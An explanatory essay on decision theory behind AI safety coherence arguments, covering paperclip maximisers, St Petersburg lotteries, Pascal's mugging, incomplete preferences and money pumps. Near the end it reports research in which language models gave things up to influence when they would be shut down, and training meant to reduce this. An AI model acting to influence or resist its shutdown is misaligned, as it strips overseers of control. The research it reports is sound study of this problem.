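Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the disposition without showing the model any menus of numbered gambles. They wrote twelve short "constitutions", which were lists of statements such as "I am risk-averse". The constitutions also specified the CARA function. One copy of the model, the teacher, had a constitution in its instructions. A second copy answered open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty, and the researchers trained it to answer more like the teacher. They drew on 960 such questions from 16 areas, including personal finance and grant-making, and repeated the experiment on two Qwen and two Gemma models.

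On the standard gambles, the character-trained models were competitive with models trained on that format. The researchers then changed the format, for example by burying the decision in a longer task, replacing numbers with words such as "likely", or asking for a free allocation of a budget. On the two Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose correctly 90 and 95 per cent of the time, against 46 to 57 per cent for the baselines. On the two Gemma models, the baselines did as well or better. The Qwen figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they are for the best of twelve constitutions.

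The larger Gemma model also failed in the opposite direction. Its character-trained version was too cautious on every gamble close to the point where a CARA agent would be indifferent. It had learned to avoid risk, but not how much to avoid. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards, which nobody had intended.

Both experiments used imaginary money and models far weaker than any that could attempt a takeover, and Thornley is a co-author of both papers. In both experiments, the trained risk aversion partly spread to decisions about saving lives and about a user's money. This is some reason to doubt that developers can confine caution to a machine's own resources, as the hedge-fund comparison requires.

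## A paperclip maximiser with no limit on the count

If there is no limit on how many paperclips an action might yield, the expected number of paperclips can be infinite for some actions. An expected-paperclip maximiser that follows its design literally may then not be an expected-utility maximiser.

### The St Petersburg lottery

Toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the prize is 2^*n* paperclips. The lottery therefore yields 2 paperclips with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its average is

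1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no finite total. This is the St Petersburg lottery, a puzzle that goes back to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. The prize is always finite, and seven times in eight it is 8 paperclips or fewer. Yet a machine that ranks options by their averages would give up any sure number of paperclips for a ticket.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, mention a variant of the St Petersburg gamble called "Petrograd", which pays one unit more, here one extra paperclip, however the coin lands. Both gambles have an infinite average, so the rule of taking the highest average gives the machine no reason to choose Petrograd over St Petersburg. The rule also doesn't distinguish a St Petersburg ticket from a one-in-a-million chance of a ticket, since a millionth of an infinite average is still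 infinite.

If the machine treats all infinite averages as equal, it breaks two of the axioms:

- Independence fails because a tiny chance of a ticket swamps everything else. The machine prefers C (10,000 paperclips with probability 0.01) to A (40 for sure). But if a coin toss will decide whether it gets its chosen option or a ticket, both choices have an infinite average and it is indifferent.
- Continuity fails because the machine prefers a ticket to a sure 100 paperclips, and a sure 100 to none, but no chance of a ticket is small enough to be worse than the sure 100.

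Completeness and transitivity still hold, because the machine can rank an infinite expected count above every finite one. A machine that values blue paperclips minus red ones can also violate completeness, because some of its lotteries combine an infinite expected gain with an infinite expected loss, which leaves the difference undefined.

The theorem for finite lotteries is untouched, because the failures begin only when the machine's preferences also cover lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

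### A repaired rule and a wasted journey

A designer could add a second rule: if one option is never worse than another and sometimes better, take it. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) studies an agent with both rules. The agent correctly prefers the Petrograd game to the St Petersburg game, but it still can't put a value on a ticket.

Suppose the lottery gives nothing if heads hasn't come up within *n* tosses. This shortened version gives *n* paperclips on average, and the full lottery is never worse and sometimes better. A ticket is therefore better than any finite number of paperclips. But a ticket always gives a finite number, so anything better than every finite number would also be better than a ticket. No outcome, finite or infinite, is therefore exactly as good as a ticket. Continuity also still fails, because even a small chance of a ticket is better than 100 paperclips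 for certain.

The repaired machine can also lose paperclips and gain nothing. Suppose it holds a ticket, and another factory offers a ticket on a different coin plus 100 paperclips in exchange. Sending a truck to make the swap uses up 50 paperclips, so the machine sends it. While the truck is on its way, the driver learns that the other ticket has won 16 paperclips. The machine's own ticket, still undecided, is worth more to it than 116 paperclips, so it calls off the swap. It would have called it off whatever the result, because every result is finite.

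A machine that foresaw its change of mind would not send the truck. But Russell and Isaacs describe another offer in which such a machine gives up 50 paperclips to avoid learning what its ticket has won. It knows that it would prefer a fresh ticket to any result, and that it would then give up 100 paperclips to swap.

Both machines violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if the possibilities are divided into a finite or infinite list, and one option is at least as good as another given each item on the list, then it is at least as good overall. For finite lists, this is equivalent to an axiom that many decision theorists already accept. Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual reasons for accepting it, such as avoiding pointless losses and never giving something up to stay ignorant, apply equally to infinite lists.

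### Savage's axioms and the bound on utility

That axiom comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage's axioms cover acts that may have a different outcome in each of infinitely many states of the world. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that the axioms imply that utility is bounded.

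A machine that maximises expected paperclips, with no limit on the count, cannot satisfy all of Savage's axioms. One of them implies that if an agent prefers an act to every outcome that a second act could yield, it must not rank the first act below the second. Suppose the first act is the St Petersburg lottery, and the second is the same lottery with 3 paperclips instead of 2 when the first toss lands heads. The machine prefers the original lottery to every prize in the improved one, because each prize is finite, so it must not rank the original below the improved version. But the improved version is better in one case and identical in all the others, so Savage's other axioms require the machine to prefer it.

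Russell and Isaacs think that rationality requires there to be no endless sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last. This is slightly weaker than requiring a bound, and it would still allow some things to be infinitely better than others, which Savage's axioms forbid. The expected-paperclip maximiser violates even this weaker condition, since outcomes with 1, 2, 4, 8 paperclips and so on form such a sequence.

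### An improvement that changes nothing

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, derives a similar conflict from very few assumptions in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*. He doesn't assume that the agent takes averages, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive.

Consider a lottery that yields no paperclips with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 7 with probability 1/16, and so on. Suppose we replace every prize with a fair coin toss between nothing and the next prize up. A prize of 0 becomes an even chance of 1, a prize of 1 becomes an even chance of 3, and a prize of 3 becomes an even chance of 7. Each toss yields half a paperclip more on average than the prize it replaces, so the machine prefers every replacement.

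But the new lottery yields 1 paperclip with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, so it is the same as the original lottery. If improving every part of a lottery must improve the whole, the machine prefers this lottery to an identical one.

A machine that scores blue paperclips minus red ones has a worse problem, because whether a lottery looks good can depend on how we group the outcomes. Suppose its score will be +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +7 with probability 1/8, −15 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each score by its probability gives +1/2, −3/4, +7/8, −15/16, and so on. If we pair the first term with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is negative, so the lottery looks worse than a score of zero. If we instead leave the first term alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with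 the fifth, and so on, every group is positive, so the lottery looks better than zero.

Christiano thinks the easiest way out is to give up unbounded utilities. He adds that someone who really has such preferences can't simply decide not to have them, and suggests that this person instead stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

### Machines that consider every computable world

Nobody is likely to offer a machine a St Petersburg ticket, but its own uncertainty about the world may have the same structure. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds numbers into an unknown environment and gets numbers back. It has tried finitely many inputs and is thinking about a new one. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

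- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far.
- More complicated functions may have lower probabilities, but some computable function sets a positive floor under them.
- The agent's utility function is unbounded, and its size is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

De Blanc proves that the expected utility of the new input then does not converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

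A short program can produce an enormous number. Suppose each extra bit in a program halves its probability. Changing "10^10" to "10^10^10" adds three characters, or 24 bits, which divides the probability by about 17 million, while the number gains almost ten billion digits.

De Blanc generalises this idea by numbering all programs and defining B(*n*) as the largest output that any program up to number *n* gives for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish. B grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc then turns the programs that produce B's values into hypotheses that fit the data so far and lead to a positive or negative utility whose size is at least B's value. Their probabilities shrink too slowly to offset this, so infinitely many of them each add or subtract at least 1, and the expected-utility sum does not converge. A count of paperclips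 is never negative, so the sum for every action is infinite and all actions tie.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the agent's hypotheses include every computable function consistent with the data. In the forum discussion *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant tries to refute the theorem by choosing a convenient set of hypotheses that doesn't meet this assumption.

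In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If the agent's utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. De Blanc assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption. A paperclip maximiser of this kind would count the paperclips its cameras show, whereas Yudkowsky's machine counts paperclips in the world. The argument should still apply to Yudkowsky's machine if each of its hypotheses is a program that computes how many paperclips the world will contain.

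De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including using a smaller set of hypotheses or a utility function that no computer can calculate. He thinks using a bounded utility function may be the simplest.

### Pascal's mugging

One enormous prize can cause trouble without any infinite sum. Suppose a stranger asks the machine for 100 paperclips and promises to return with 10^30. The machine thinks the chance that the stranger can and will do this is 10^−20. The promise is worth

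10^−20 × 10^30 = 10^10

or ten billion paperclips, so the machine pays. It would also choose the promise over A, B and C, which average 40, 60 and 100.

Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens an unimaginably large number of people. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a large enough reward.

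The only objection to the machine paying is that it looks foolish. Paying breaks no axiom, because the promise is a lottery with two outcomes and a finite average.

Diminishing returns alone don't stop the mugger. The machine that averages ln(1+N) would refuse 10^30 paperclips at these odds, but it would give up A if promised a number of paperclips about 1.6 × 10^20 digits long. Only a curve with a ceiling, such as the exponential one, makes the machine refuse every promise at these odds.

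The machine might instead doubt larger promises more. If it never gave a promise of N paperclips a probability above 1/N, no promise would be worth more than one paperclip in expectation. Commenters on Christiano's post call this a "leverage penalty". A prior that favours short programs doesn't impose it, because some huge numbers have short descriptions. One commenter adds that the penalty may suit claims that a single decision has gigantic effects, but not claims that the universe is gigantic. A huge universe might contain N copies of the machine, each deciding about one paperclip, so their choices together would affect N paperclips.

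### The cost of refusing and the cost of accepting

Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing all such bets has a drawback, even for agents that don't take averages. In their example, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an improvement because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

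If an agent will always accept a slightly lower chance of a prize when the prize is made large enough, and its preferences are transitive, it must prefer a minuscule chance of a vast prize to a sure year of life. Beckstead and Thomas call this *recklessness*. They call an agent *timid* if it sometimes rejects a slightly less likely prize however large the prize becomes. An agent can avoid both only if its preferences are intransitive. An expected-utility maximiser is timid if its utility is bounded and reckless if it is unbounded, so the expected-paperclip maximiser is reckless.

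Recklessness leads back to the St Petersburg paradox. Given any prize, a reckless agent prefers a 1/2 chance of some larger prize. It also prefers a 1/4 chance of a still larger prize to that second prize, and so on. A single lottery can offer all the larger prizes with those probabilities. If an option that is never worse than another must be at least as good, this lottery is better than every prize it could pay. But anything better than every prize a lottery could pay should be better than the lottery, so this lottery would have to be better than itself, which is impossible.

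Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, nevertheless argues for accepting such bets. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the distant future. He argues that funding the research is better, and he gives reasons to distrust the intuition against it, such as the finding that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in a hundred as one in a million.

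Wilkinson grants that some people will happily reject one of the devil's swaps, so he adds further arguments. In one, he claims that an agent that refuses these bets must either change its rankings when every prize grows in the same proportion or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences between lotteries. A machine that ignores every paperclip beyond the thousandth changes its rankings. It prefers B, a 0.6 chance of 100 paperclips, to A, a sure 40, because B's expected count is 60. If we multiply every prize by 100, A becomes a sure 4,000, which counts as 1,000, and B becomes a 0.6 chance of 10,000, which counts as 600. The machine now prefers A.

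This inconsistency matters less to a designer than to a moral philosopher. Wilkinson asks which outcomes are better, and it would be strange if multiplying all the lives at stake changed the answer. A designer may accept an odd pattern in a machine's choices if the pattern stops strangers from robbing it.

Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to think. They imagine a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of extra years of life, however small, as long as the number of years was large enough. His preferences seem reasonable to them, but if he faced a St Petersburg lottery over years of life, he would make the same mistakes as the machine with the truck.

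### A finite universe

A commenter on Christiano's post points out that the part of the universe we can affect may have only finitely many possible states. If that part can hold at most 2^100 paperclips, about 1.3 × 10^30, every average is finite and the VNM theorem applies to all the machine's lotteries. The St Petersburg lottery, with its prizes capped at this limit, averages just 101 paperclips, which is barely better than C.

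The limit doesn't stop the mugger, because 10^30 paperclips is still below it. The limit also keeps the expected number of paperclips finite only if the machine is certain of it. If the machine assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to physics allowing endless paperclips and its future resembling a St Petersburg lottery, the expected number is infinite again. Tarsney and Wilkinson note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that the mere possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined.

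### A cap on the count

The designer could instead cap the machine's utility, so that paperclips beyond some number M add nothing. Every average is then at most M, whatever the machine believes about physics. With M at 10^12, the mugger's promise is worth 10^−8 of a paperclip and the machine refuses. The cap has to be low enough, though, because with M at 10^22 the promise would be worth 100, as much as C.

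The cap makes the machine timid, so it would take a guaranteed 10^12 paperclips over a 0.999 chance of 10^40. Its choices may also depend on things it can't affect. If it counts every paperclip in the universe and learns that a distant civilisation has already made 10^12, it no longer cares how many it makes.

In practice the machine would never be quite certain of such a fact, and Beckstead and Thomas show that bounded utility can then give remote possibilities enormous weight. Suppose historical records show that 10^12 indestructible paperclips already exist, and the machine thinks there is one chance in a million that the records are forged and almost none exist. One plan makes a million paperclips if the records are genuine, and another makes a single paperclip if they are forged. The machine chooses the second plan, because another paperclip adds to its utility only if the records are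 forged.

A cap on utility doesn't limit the machine's effort. After making 10^12 paperclips, it could still spend all its remaining resources on recounting them, guarding them and making spares, since each precaution slightly raises the chance that it really has 10^12.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The machine could also keep its linear count and ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. It would then refuse the mugger, but its choices would depend on how finely it describes the outcomes. If a factory is equally likely to make any number of paperclips from one to ten million, each exact number has a probability of one in ten million. A machine with a threshold of one in a million would ignore them all.

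Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version, in which the machine gives almost no weight to the best and worst ends of the whole range of results. This version neglects small chances less severely than the median rule does, but it breaks independence in the same way. Suppose the machine disregards any best or worst results with a combined probability below 0.008. It prefers C to A, but it switches to A if a coin toss will decide whether its chosen option is cancelled, because the toss halves C's chance of success to 0.005.

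The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that an agent may ignore small probabilities, because no real agent can calculate with perfect precision and a rule of choice must therefore allow a small margin of error. Wilkinson replies that the threshold for ignoring a probability would then need a margin of error too. If the machine may ignore probabilities below the threshold, it may also ignore those just above it, and by repeating this step it could ignore every probability.

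The machine remains reckless just above whatever threshold the designer sets. For example, if it ignores chances below 0.00001, it would still give up any sure number of paperclips for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough number.

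## An agent that cannot compare all its options

Every machine so far could rank any two certain outcomes. Suppose a machine values both paperclips and staples but has no rate of exchange between them. It prefers one bundle to another only if the first has at least as many of each and more of at least one. It prefers 11 paperclips to 10, but it has no preference between 11 paperclips and 10 staples.

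This machine violates completeness, so it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. An expected-paperclip maximiser satisfies completeness because its designer built it to rank all its options by the expected number of paperclips. Coherence arguments are supposed to show that a capable machine will end up with complete preferences even if nobody built it that way, so they matter only for machines that weren't given complete preferences by design.

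### A gap is not a tie

An agent may have no preference between two options because it is indifferent, or because it has a *preferential gap* and cannot rank them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley distinguishes the two by improving one option slightly. A machine that counts all fasteners together is indifferent between 10 paperclips and 10 staples, and one extra paperclip would make it prefer the paperclips. The two-count machine has a preferential gap between them, and would still have no preference if a thousand paperclips were added.

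A machine that has to act will pick something, perhaps at random, so its choice alone doesn't show whether it was indifferent or unable to compare the options. The improvement test can't show this without further assumptions either. A machine might prefer 11 paperclips to 10 but show no preference between 10 staples and either number of paperclips. It could be unable to compare staples with paperclips, or it could be indifferent in both cases and violate transitivity. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out which rationality conditions an observer must assume before such a test reveals incompleteness.

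### A set of utility functions

The two-count machine can also compare lotteries. It prefers one lottery to another if the average number of paperclips and the average number of staples are both at least as high, and one of them is higher. This is a simple case of a *multi-utility representation*, in which an agent has a set of utility functions instead of one. It treats lottery *p* as at least as good as lottery *q* exactly when

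Σ *p*(*x*) × *u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *q*(*x*) × *u*(*x*)

for every function *u* in the set. If two functions disagree, the agent has a gap.

The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences have such a representation if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity. Their version requires that if a preference holds at every step of a converging series of lotteries, it also holds, at least weakly, at the limit. The two-count machine satisfies this version but not the von Neumann–Morgenstern one. It prefers 11 paperclips and 10 staples to 10 of each, and 10 of each to nothing. But if there is any chance of getting nothing instead of the best bundle, the average number of staples falls below 10, and the machine no longer prefers that lottery to 10 of each.

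Each function in the set is cardinal. If we replace the paperclip count N with ln(1+N) and leave the staple count alone, the machine ranks guaranteed bundles as before, but some of its preferences between gambles change, as they would for a machine that counts only paperclips.

However, the two functions have no common unit. Multiplying every staple score by a thousand changes none of the machine's preferences, whereas rescaling one region's scores would have changed the plans of the planner that added up scores across regions. So the two-count machine has two cardinal scales, but neither helps it compare 11 paperclips with 10 staples.

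A designer can also make the gaps narrower. Suppose the set contains every function of the form paperclips + *k* × staples, with *k* anywhere from 0.5 to 2. The machine then prefers 30 staples to 11 paperclips, because the staples are worth at least 15 paperclips at every value of *k*. It still cannot compare 11 paperclips with 10 staples, because the staples are worth anywhere from 5 to 20 paperclips. If the designer shrinks the range to a single value of *k*, the gaps disappear and the machine becomes an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

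### The money pump for completeness

The two-count machine holds 11 paperclips. A trader offers 10 staples for them, and the machine may accept, since it doesn't prefer the 11 paperclips to the 10 staples. The trader then offers 10 paperclips for the 10 staples, and the machine may accept again. It would then have 10 paperclips when it could have kept 11. This can happen even if the machine knew about both offers from the start.

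Gustafsson calls this kind of pump "non-forcing" in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A machine with circular preferences has to accept the losing trades or act against a preference. The two-count machine could keep the staples without acting against any preference, and the trader would then have exchanged 10 staples for 11 paperclips.

Thornley proposes a rule that blocks the pump by forbidding the agent to take any option worse than one it has already turned down. When the machine swaps its 11 paperclips for staples, it has turned them down, so it can't later trade the staples for 10 paperclips.

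The rule never requires the machine to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B, which is worse than A, and C. The rule requires it to take C. This would go against a preference only if C were worse than B and therefore, by transitivity, worse than A. But a machine that foresaw a choice between two options worse than A would have kept A.

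The rule can fail if the machine does not foresee an offer. Suppose the machine swaps its 11 paperclips for 10 staples and then has to choose between 10 paperclips and 9. The rule forbids both options. Thornley would blame a loss like this on the machine's ignorance instead of its preferences, which seems fair, but the designer still has to add an instruction for such cases.

The rule also takes memory. The machine can forget that it refused 9 paperclips once it has refused 11, but it can't always shorten the list in this way. If it has refused 100 paperclips, 99 paperclips and a staple, 98 paperclips and two staples, and so on up to 100 staples, it must remember all 101 bundles, because none is better than another. A machine with a fixed exchange rate needs only one number and no history. One person replying to *There are no coherence theorems* asks whether a machine could put that memory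 to better use. Another points out that complete preferences can be demanding too, since working out a consistent score for every possible trade may take too much computation.

### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson also constructs a pump that doesn't rely on the machine happening to make the wrong choice. In a version with paperclips and staples, the machine holds 11 paperclips and receives up to four offers for them, one at a time, until it accepts one.

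1. 10 paperclips
2. 9 paperclips
3. 10 staples
4. 9 staples

If the machine refuses every offer, it keeps its 11 paperclips. But suppose it is cautious and accepts an offer whenever moving on to a later choice might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers.

At the fourth offer, the agent cannot compare 11 paperclips with 9 staples, so it might take either. Refusing the third offer could leave it with 9 staples instead of the 10 on offer, and could not lead to anything it prefers to those 10, so it would accept. At the second offer, it is then choosing between 9 paperclips and 10 staples, and again it might take either. Refusing the first offer could leave it with 9 paperclips instead of 10, and could not lead to anything it prefers to 10 paperclips. It accepts the first offer and loses a paperclip.

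Gustafsson derives this kind of caution from the simpler pump. Going from 11 paperclips to 10 staples to 10 paperclips is irrational, so at least one of the two steps must be irrational. He argues that it can't be the second, because a choice should depend only on the options still open (a premise he calls Decision-Tree Separability), and by then the 11 paperclips are no longer available. So the first step must be irrational, and he holds that this is true whatever the machine does next, because the rationality of a choice can't depend on what actually happens afterwards.

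Thornley's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability because it makes the machine's choices depend on what it has already refused. A machine that follows the rule can safely refuse all four offers. Once it has refused 10 staples, it won't accept 9 staples, and once it has refused 10 paperclips, it won't accept 9 paperclips. Refusing the first offer therefore can't lead to anything worse than 10 paperclips.

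Gustafsson draws a conclusion about what rationality requires, and elsewhere in the book he argues against agents that escape money pumps by sticking to a plan. Thornley disputes the prediction that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. That prediction depends on the machines actually behaving as Decision-Tree Separability says, and a designer can prevent this by having them store a list. The objection in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* is therefore stronger here than it was for the median maximiser, which could lose a paperclip even with foresight.

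### Planning ahead without an exchange rate

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests a different rule in *Why subagents?* According to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems*, Wentworth's machine trades only when it strictly prefers the new option to what it has. It would refuse to swap 11 paperclips for 10 staples, so the first pump never starts. But suppose it holds 10 paperclips and could trade them for 10 staples, then trade the staples for 11 paperclips. It would refuse the first trade and keep 10 paperclips when it could have had 11.

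Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this loss by itself, because the machine has turned nothing down when the first offer arrives. The machine also has to look ahead, compare the results of whole plans and discard any plan whose result is worse than another's. Like Thornley, the philosopher Sami Petersen denies that an agent with gaps must be exploitable. His *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a formal choice rule for such agents and argues that it protects them from money pumps.

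Planning is harder when chance is involved. Suppose the machine has 10 paperclips and 10 staples, and a fair coin will decide which of two offers it gets. On heads it can buy one staple for three paperclips, and on tails it can buy one for one paperclip. It has no preference between accepting and declining either trade on its own. The table gives the averages for two of its possible plans.

| Plan | Average paperclips | Average staples |
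|---|---|---|
| Buy on heads only | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Buy on tails only | **9.5** | 10.5 |

Before the toss, the machine prefers the plan of buying only on tails. If it waits and picks arbitrarily after the toss, it may follow the worse plan, although it never takes anything worse than an option it has refused. This is a loss on average, though not a sure loss.

To avoid all such losses, the machine has to choose as if it had an exchange rate. Buying only on tails is the best plan at any rate between one and three paperclips per staple. More generally, if there are finitely many plans and the machine can randomise between them, a plan that no other plan or mixture beats is the best at some exchange rate.

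This gives some support to a reply to Thornley, that the machine's preferences may have gaps but its behaviour will look complete from the outside. But the machine's preferences don't determine which rate it uses. It could use two paperclips per staple in this problem and five in the next, and another machine with the same preferences could do the reverse. Thornley answers a similar objection by saying that an observer can detect gaps from behaviour alone, once we have specified what the preferences are about. He adds that without that specification, we can't predict anything from a coherence argument.

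### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley attacks an old claim in AI safety, that an agent which doesn't defeat its own aims will look like an expected-utility maximiser. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) argues for it with the example of a person who wastes time on taxi rides because their preferences run in a circle. Any consistent ordering would avoid the waste. Yudkowsky presents this as one instance of "a large family of coherence theorems", which he thinks all show that the claim is true.

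The two-count machine never trades in a circle, because every trade it strictly prefers raises at least one count and lowers neither. The taxi argument therefore gives it no reason to adopt an exchange rate between the two. The disputed premise is that avoiding this kind of waste requires a single utility function.

*There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of the theorems people cite establishes that premise. The VNM theorem and Savage's theorem show that agents which satisfy certain axioms have a utility function, but neither is about losses. Dutch book results show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy is unbeaten by any other policy exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities,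 but the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro set out his argument from vulnerabilities and, on Thornley's reading, overlooked completeness. He also notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Those arguments therefore fail without completeness, although an agent with gaps in its preferences may still satisfy some of the other axioms, as the two-count machine does.

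Many of the replies object to the title. One critic argued that all theorems have conditions, and that a summary in plain English can't list every one. Another compared the post to denying that impossibility theorems about voting exist because their assumptions sometimes fail. The first critic also offered a small theorem that an agent's preferences aren't circular if it has a price for switching between any two states of the world and nobody can pump money out of it. But the critic acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

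The critic and Thornley ended up agreeing on most of the substance. The critic thought that coherence theorems can't show that AI is dangerous unless somebody also argues that AI systems will have goals. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier writers had made an error or only left out a condition.

A more substantial challenge was to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. One answer was a system trained to imitate people, whose preferences have gaps. Another was a system that does nothing in situations unlike its training. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a related view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that people hold values that no single scale can capture, and they reject the premise that a rational agent or a well-designed AI system must maximise expected utility.

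### Whether machines will avoid exploitation

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, breaks the coherence argument into separate premises. One is that an agent which violates any of the four axioms is open to exploitation by a money pump. Another is that highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable. (He also asks whether knowing that a system maximises expected utility would tell us anything about its behaviour, which is a separate problem.)

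Bales rejects the first premise because he thinks it fails for continuity. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purpose, which is to model how AI systems behave. A machine that refuses any risk of ending with nothing would give up one paperclip to remove a one-in-a-billion risk, or a risk a thousand times smaller. That may be foolish, but it isn't a guaranteed loss. Bales mentions formal models that do without both continuity and completeness, though he worries that they may allow so many kinds of behaviour that they are uninformative.

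His case against the second premise applies directly to machines with gaps in their preferences. Exploitable preferences might persist in AI systems even though developers will work hard to make the systems competent and competition will favour the better ones. Companies also face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. Either these circular preferences do little harm in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

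An exploiter would need to know the machine's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. They could often cheat the machine in other ways, such as by lying to it or knowing more about the market. Satisfying the axioms to guard against exploitation also takes work that could go into something else, and exact expected-utility maximisation can require an infeasible amount of computation.

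Bales adds that a machine with circular preferences might not want to build a successor without them. If the machine prefers C to A and the successor prefers A to C, the successor will pay to swap C for A, which the machine considers harmful. This harm is smaller for a machine with gaps in its preferences. If the two-count machine builds a successor that values a staple at two paperclips, the successor would give up 19 paperclips for 10 staples, a trade that the two-count machine regards as neither better nor worse.

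Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will probably push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, but not all the way, and that the push will be strongest in situations they are likely to meet. The push seems weak for the two-count machine, because a trader who tries the simple pump can't rely on the machine to take the second step.

### Gaps as a way to accept shutdown

Thornley wants to use gaps to build agents that don't resist being switched off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training an agent to have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. Such a paperclip machine would prefer 10 paperclips to 9 if it ran for a year either way, but it would have a gap between any one-year future and any two-year future. It should therefore not give up paperclips to change when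 it is switched off. The training method lowers the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses futures of the same length, so the agent learns to pick between lengths at random while still pursuing its goal within each. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models and tested them in unfamiliar situations where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. According to a forum summary of the paper, training cut the average probability that a model would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less.

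## A robot that only twitches: utility functions fitted to any behaviour

The machine that counts paperclips and staples plainly has goals, but it is not an expected-utility maximiser. A robot that only twitches has no goals in any ordinary sense, yet Shah (2018) shows in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that it always maximises some utility function we can write down.

### Fitting the function

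A *history* is a complete record of what the robot observes and does. A *policy* is a rule that gives its next action after every possible history so far. Suppose a fixed list of random numbers drives the robot's motors, so that its policy is settled in advance. Now define a utility function over complete histories *h*:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the robot's policy gives, and 0 otherwise

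The robot gets a utility of 1 whatever happens around it, and any policy that might act differently has a lower expected utility. The same construction works for a robot that always picks the option labelled "A".

Shah's formula scores each step separately, giving 1 for every action that matches the policy. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same idea noticed that this version can fail if the robot's run can end early. If the third twitch burns out the motor and ends the run, following the policy scores 3, but skipping that twitch and then following the policy up to the tenth step would score 9. The robot's actual behaviour therefore doesn't maximise the score. The all-or-nothing version avoids this problem.

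A machine that loses three paperclips in a money pump can also count as maximising a fitted utility function, because it might have wanted exactly that series of swaps. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. She is back where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

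Shah thinks people probably will build machines with goals, and denies only that this follows from the VNM axioms. He suggests that if an argument for the danger of AI works, it should also work in a world where the machine foresees everything. In that world the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and it would be very strange if that were enough to make a machine take over the world.

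### What a fixed quantity rules out

A robot that twitches left or right ten times has 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of twitches. For each sequence, we can fit a utility function that ranks it above all the others, so the claim that the robot maximises some utility function over histories rules out none of them. The claim that it maximises expected paperclips rules out every sequence except those with the highest expected count, and we can make that claim before the robot moves. Suppose we offer a supposed expected-paperclip maximiser a choice between 40 paperclips for sure and a one per cent chance of 10,000. If it takes the 40, either the claim is false or the robot assigns different odds to the gamble than we do.

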